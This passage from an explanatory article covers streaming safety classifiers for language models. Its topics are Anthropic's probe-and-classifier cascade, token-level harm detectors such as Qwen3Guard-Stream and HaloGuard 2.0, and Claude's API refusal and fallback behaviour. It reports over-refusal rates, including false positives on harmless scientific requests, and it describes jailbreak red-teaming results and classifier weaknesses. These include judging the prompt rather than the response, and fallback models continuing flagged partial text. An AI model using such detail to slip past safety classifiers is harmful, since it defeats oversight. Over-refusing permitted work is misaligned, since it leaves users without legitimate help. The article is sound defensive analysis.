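If a harmful response has only three scored positions, with averages of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe can rate the first two as harmless almost without penalty. In a harmless response, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, which is where a false positive would occur. In tests on stored jailbreaks, the probe did best with both changes.

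When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, or a probability of 33%. The probe's score alone would give 88%. Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers of different sizes.

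Testers tried to jailbreak each version. In the table below, a serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation, with the old design as 100 | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
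| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the classifiers now add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence for better resistance to jailbreaks is weaker. Testers found one serious flaw in the final version in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate they would have found about 3.7, so some of the improvement could be luck. The old design had also proved weaker than the 2025 results suggested. Four attacks on it got answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail.

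Other systems also check in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards for biology start with a fast classifier that picks out content on the subject and passes it to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts rather than a topic. *TrajGuard* runs a second check only when the main model's internal activity remains suspicious over a series of tokens. It stopped 95% of attempts on average across 12 types of jailbreak, with a false positive rate below 1.5% and 5.2 milliseconds of processing per token.

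### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

The final version scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the rate of refusals of harmless queries, down 87% from the original 0.38%. The research paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any that were harmful. Under either definition, false positives make up at most about 0.05% of traffic. The 87% drop is less well supported, because the two rates come from different rules, traffic and models. In the paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the final version reduced refusals by about a third. Two intermediate versions refused fewer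 queries than the final one.

The false-positive rate per request also differs from the rate a person experiences, because an AI agent may call the model hundreds of times during one task. If each of 200 calls had an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive, 9.5% of tasks would have at least one. In practice, false positives cluster, so most agents would have none, while one working on vaccines might have many. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, a difference that a single rate for all traffic would not show.

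### Marking where the harm begins

Anthropic's training labels apply to complete responses, so a harmless introduction gets the same label as the dangerous instructions after it. Developers of open classifiers have tried to label individual tokens instead.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Streaming Content Monitor. The team had a language model mark the harmful sentences in each response, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. In "Your brother is a worthless liar", this rule labels "brother" as harmful, as well as "worthless" and "liar". The labels are crude, but the team thought two alternatives looked worse, including asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. An additional loss term links the token scores to the whole response, so that if the response is harmful, at least one token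 should get a high score.

The monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens as harmful, which need not be consecutive. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped responses that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses that the monitor caught from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

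Alibaba's Qwen team looked for the first token at which a response becomes unsafe. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Cut the response after each token and have several language models write possible endings.
2. Mark the prefix as suspicious if at least 85% of the completed texts are unsafe or controversial.
3. Ask a large language model whether the prefix is unsafe as it stands, without guessing what comes next.

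The first token that passes both checks becomes the boundary, and every later token counts as unsafe. The third step matters because a response to an abusive request may begin with harmless words such as "Sure, here is", even though nearly all of its possible endings may be abusive. Kavumba and colleagues also sample endings and score them with Qwen3Guard, but they train their classifier to predict harm before it appears. Their classifier can therefore stop a harmful response earlier, but it may also stop a response that would have stayed harmless.

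The classifier Qwen3Guard-Stream stops a response when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe. It also has a "controversial" label for content that some products allow and others forbid, and developers can choose whether to block that content.

HaloGuard 2.0, from the company Astroware AI, marks the first character of the passage that makes a response unsafe. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found that even with such exact labels, a classifier can learn to judge the prompt and ignore the response. It could do well this way on their first training set because 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token.

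A test of whether the classifier was judging the question instead of the response used 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The classifier flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the harmful one in 13.9%. It never flagged only the safe one. When it flagged a harmful response, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. An evaluation that looked only at the final verdict would seem to show that the classifier had caught these responses promptly, although it had mostly judged the question.

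The team then generated 106,043 new responses in matched pairs, about half of them safe and half unsafe. The same language model wrote both responses in a pair so that writing style would not reveal the label. About half of the unsafe responses began harmlessly. Matching was essential because relabelling safe responses without adding unsafe counterparts had made the classifier treat whole topics as safe. In that earlier attempt, the team relabelled about 19,000 borderline responses as safe, which halved the false positive rate but also reduced the share of unsafe responses caught by 17 percentage points.

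HaloGuard stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The first rule catches a harmful answer one token long, which any rule that requires several high-scoring tokens in a row would miss. Some developers use no labels for individual tokens, as in *NExT-Guard* (2026), which also needs no training.

### Comparing delays and false positives

The developers of these classifiers measured delays and errors in different ways:

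| Classifier | How early it reacts | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion parameters | after 18% of a harmful response on average | 2.3% of harmless responses |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | first alarm in the correct sentence for 86% of harmful responses | combined accuracy score only |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8 billion parameters | detected 48% of harm that began mid-response, in an earlier version | 14.3% of safe responses |

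The 18% figure for the Streaming Content Monitor is a share of the whole response, not the distance from the first harmful word. Harmful responses in its dataset average about 416 words, so the monitor typically stops them after about 75. By then the user may already have received several harmful sentences if the harm starts in the first one, while a response that turns harmful halfway through would be stopped before any harmful text appears.

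Qwen3Guard-Stream's figure is more informative because people marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 responses. But even when the classifier flags the correct sentence, it can do so as late as the sentence's last word. In responses that include the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases.

The false positive rates mostly reflect the difficulty of the test material. Li and colleagues tested their monitor on responses from the same collection as its training data. HaloGuard's 14.3% comes from six outside benchmarks, some of them full of safe answers to alarming questions. Its rate on individual benchmarks ranged from zero to 27.0%. On one that contains many adversarial prompts, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of safe responses but missed 30.1% of harmful ones. These figures can't be used to predict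 what share of ordinary traffic a classifier would block.

HaloGuard's team reviewed 3,107 apparent errors from an intermediate version and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some overlap. But they also used errors on the same benchmarks to design additional training data and choose the thresholds, so HaloGuard would probably do worse on new material. Choosing the thresholds on one half of the data and testing on the other lowered the accuracy score only slightly, but the benchmarks had still influenced the training data.

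Li and colleagues' comparison with ordinary classifiers is more useful because it uses the same data throughout. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to judge complete responses wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. When the team ran it on the growing text after every token, that rate rose to 36.8%. Their monitor, which was trained on token labels, wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. A developer who runs an existing moderation model on partial text should therefore expect many more false positives.

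Such a developer would also waste computation. Rechecking the entire text every 32 tokens means processing 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token response, unless the software stores intermediate results. A streaming classifier processes each token once. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard uses 0.37 milliseconds of GPU time per token when one GPU monitors 64 responses at once. That is each response's share of a step that takes 23.7 milliseconds, and a user notices a delay only if the main model writes its next token in less time than the full step.

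Reacting early and judging accurately can also conflict. HaloGuard's final version averages the parameters of the original classifier with those of a copy trained on the matched pairs. In an earlier round, the copy alone detected 72.6% of harm that began mid-response, compared with 47.6% for the averaged version. But the averaged version had a higher combined accuracy score on the benchmarks, 81.0 compared with 76.3.

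Even a classifier that reacts correctly lets through the harmful text written before it raises an alarm. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text for the most serious risks. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a buffer of 40 tokens. When Qwen3Guard-Stream raised an alarm, the software deleted the unsafe text and had the model try again, up to five times. The share of safe responses from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, according to a larger Qwen model, and their judged quality rose too. Users waited for an average of about 70 additional tokens. With the small model's reasoning switched on, the share of safe responses rose only to 72.0%, and the wait grew to 101 tokens.

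### How Claude's API ends a response

Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API has been able to end a response partway through when a classifier intervenes. The developer's software then has to remove or rephrase the message that led to the refusal, or clear the conversation. Anthropic warns that continuing with the same history leads to more refusals.

Each refusal usually comes with a category. The categories also affect the bill, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before writing anything:

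| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | malicious software or attacks on computers | No |
| bio | biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | reproducing the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic says that these charges are meant to deter large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that they apply where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. This suggests that false positives are more common in the two free categories, although Anthropic does not publish rates for them. If a refusal comes partway through a response, the developer pays for the prompt and the text already written, whatever the category. Two of the categories also protect Anthropic's own interests.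 Its commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models.

### Passing the response to another model

A developer can ask the API to send refused requests to a fallback model automatically. Either Anthropic chooses the model based on the category of the refusal, or the developer lists up to three models. Only a classifier refusal triggers the switch, not an overloaded server. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal. Some categories have no recommended fallback. For example, if a request is refused because it asks for the model's private reasoning, the developer has to change the request.

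If a refusal interrupts a response that the software is displaying as the model writes it, the partial text stays and the fallback model continues from there. If the software is waiting for the complete response, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again from the prompt.

Continuing from the partial text is faster for the user and sensible after a false positive. If the alarm was correct, however, continuing carries a risk, because the fallback model starts from text that a classifier has just flagged as dangerous. Qi and colleagues showed that a model is much more likely to complete a harmful answer that has already begun than to start one. Their experiments used older open models, and Anthropic's fallback models can have classifiers of their own, so it is unclear how large the risk is in practice. Developers can avoid it by waiting for complete responses or by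 discarding the partial text and retrying.

Fallback also changes which model the user is talking to. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model according to its abilities, so the replacement may be less capable. The API reports the name of the model that answered and marks the point in the text where one model took over. For about an hour after that, it can send messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, since the original would probably refuse again. Those responses include the model's name but no marker, because no handover took place. Developers can therefore always detect a switch, but users of their products will know only if the developer shows it.

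One user request to an agent can lead to several refusals, for instance when a main agent hands parts of the work to other agents. The fallback setting does not carry over to the other agents' calls, so the main agent may continue with a fallback model after a refusal while another agent stops. Anthropic advises developers to set a fallback for every call and to count refusals separately from responses that a fallback model completed.
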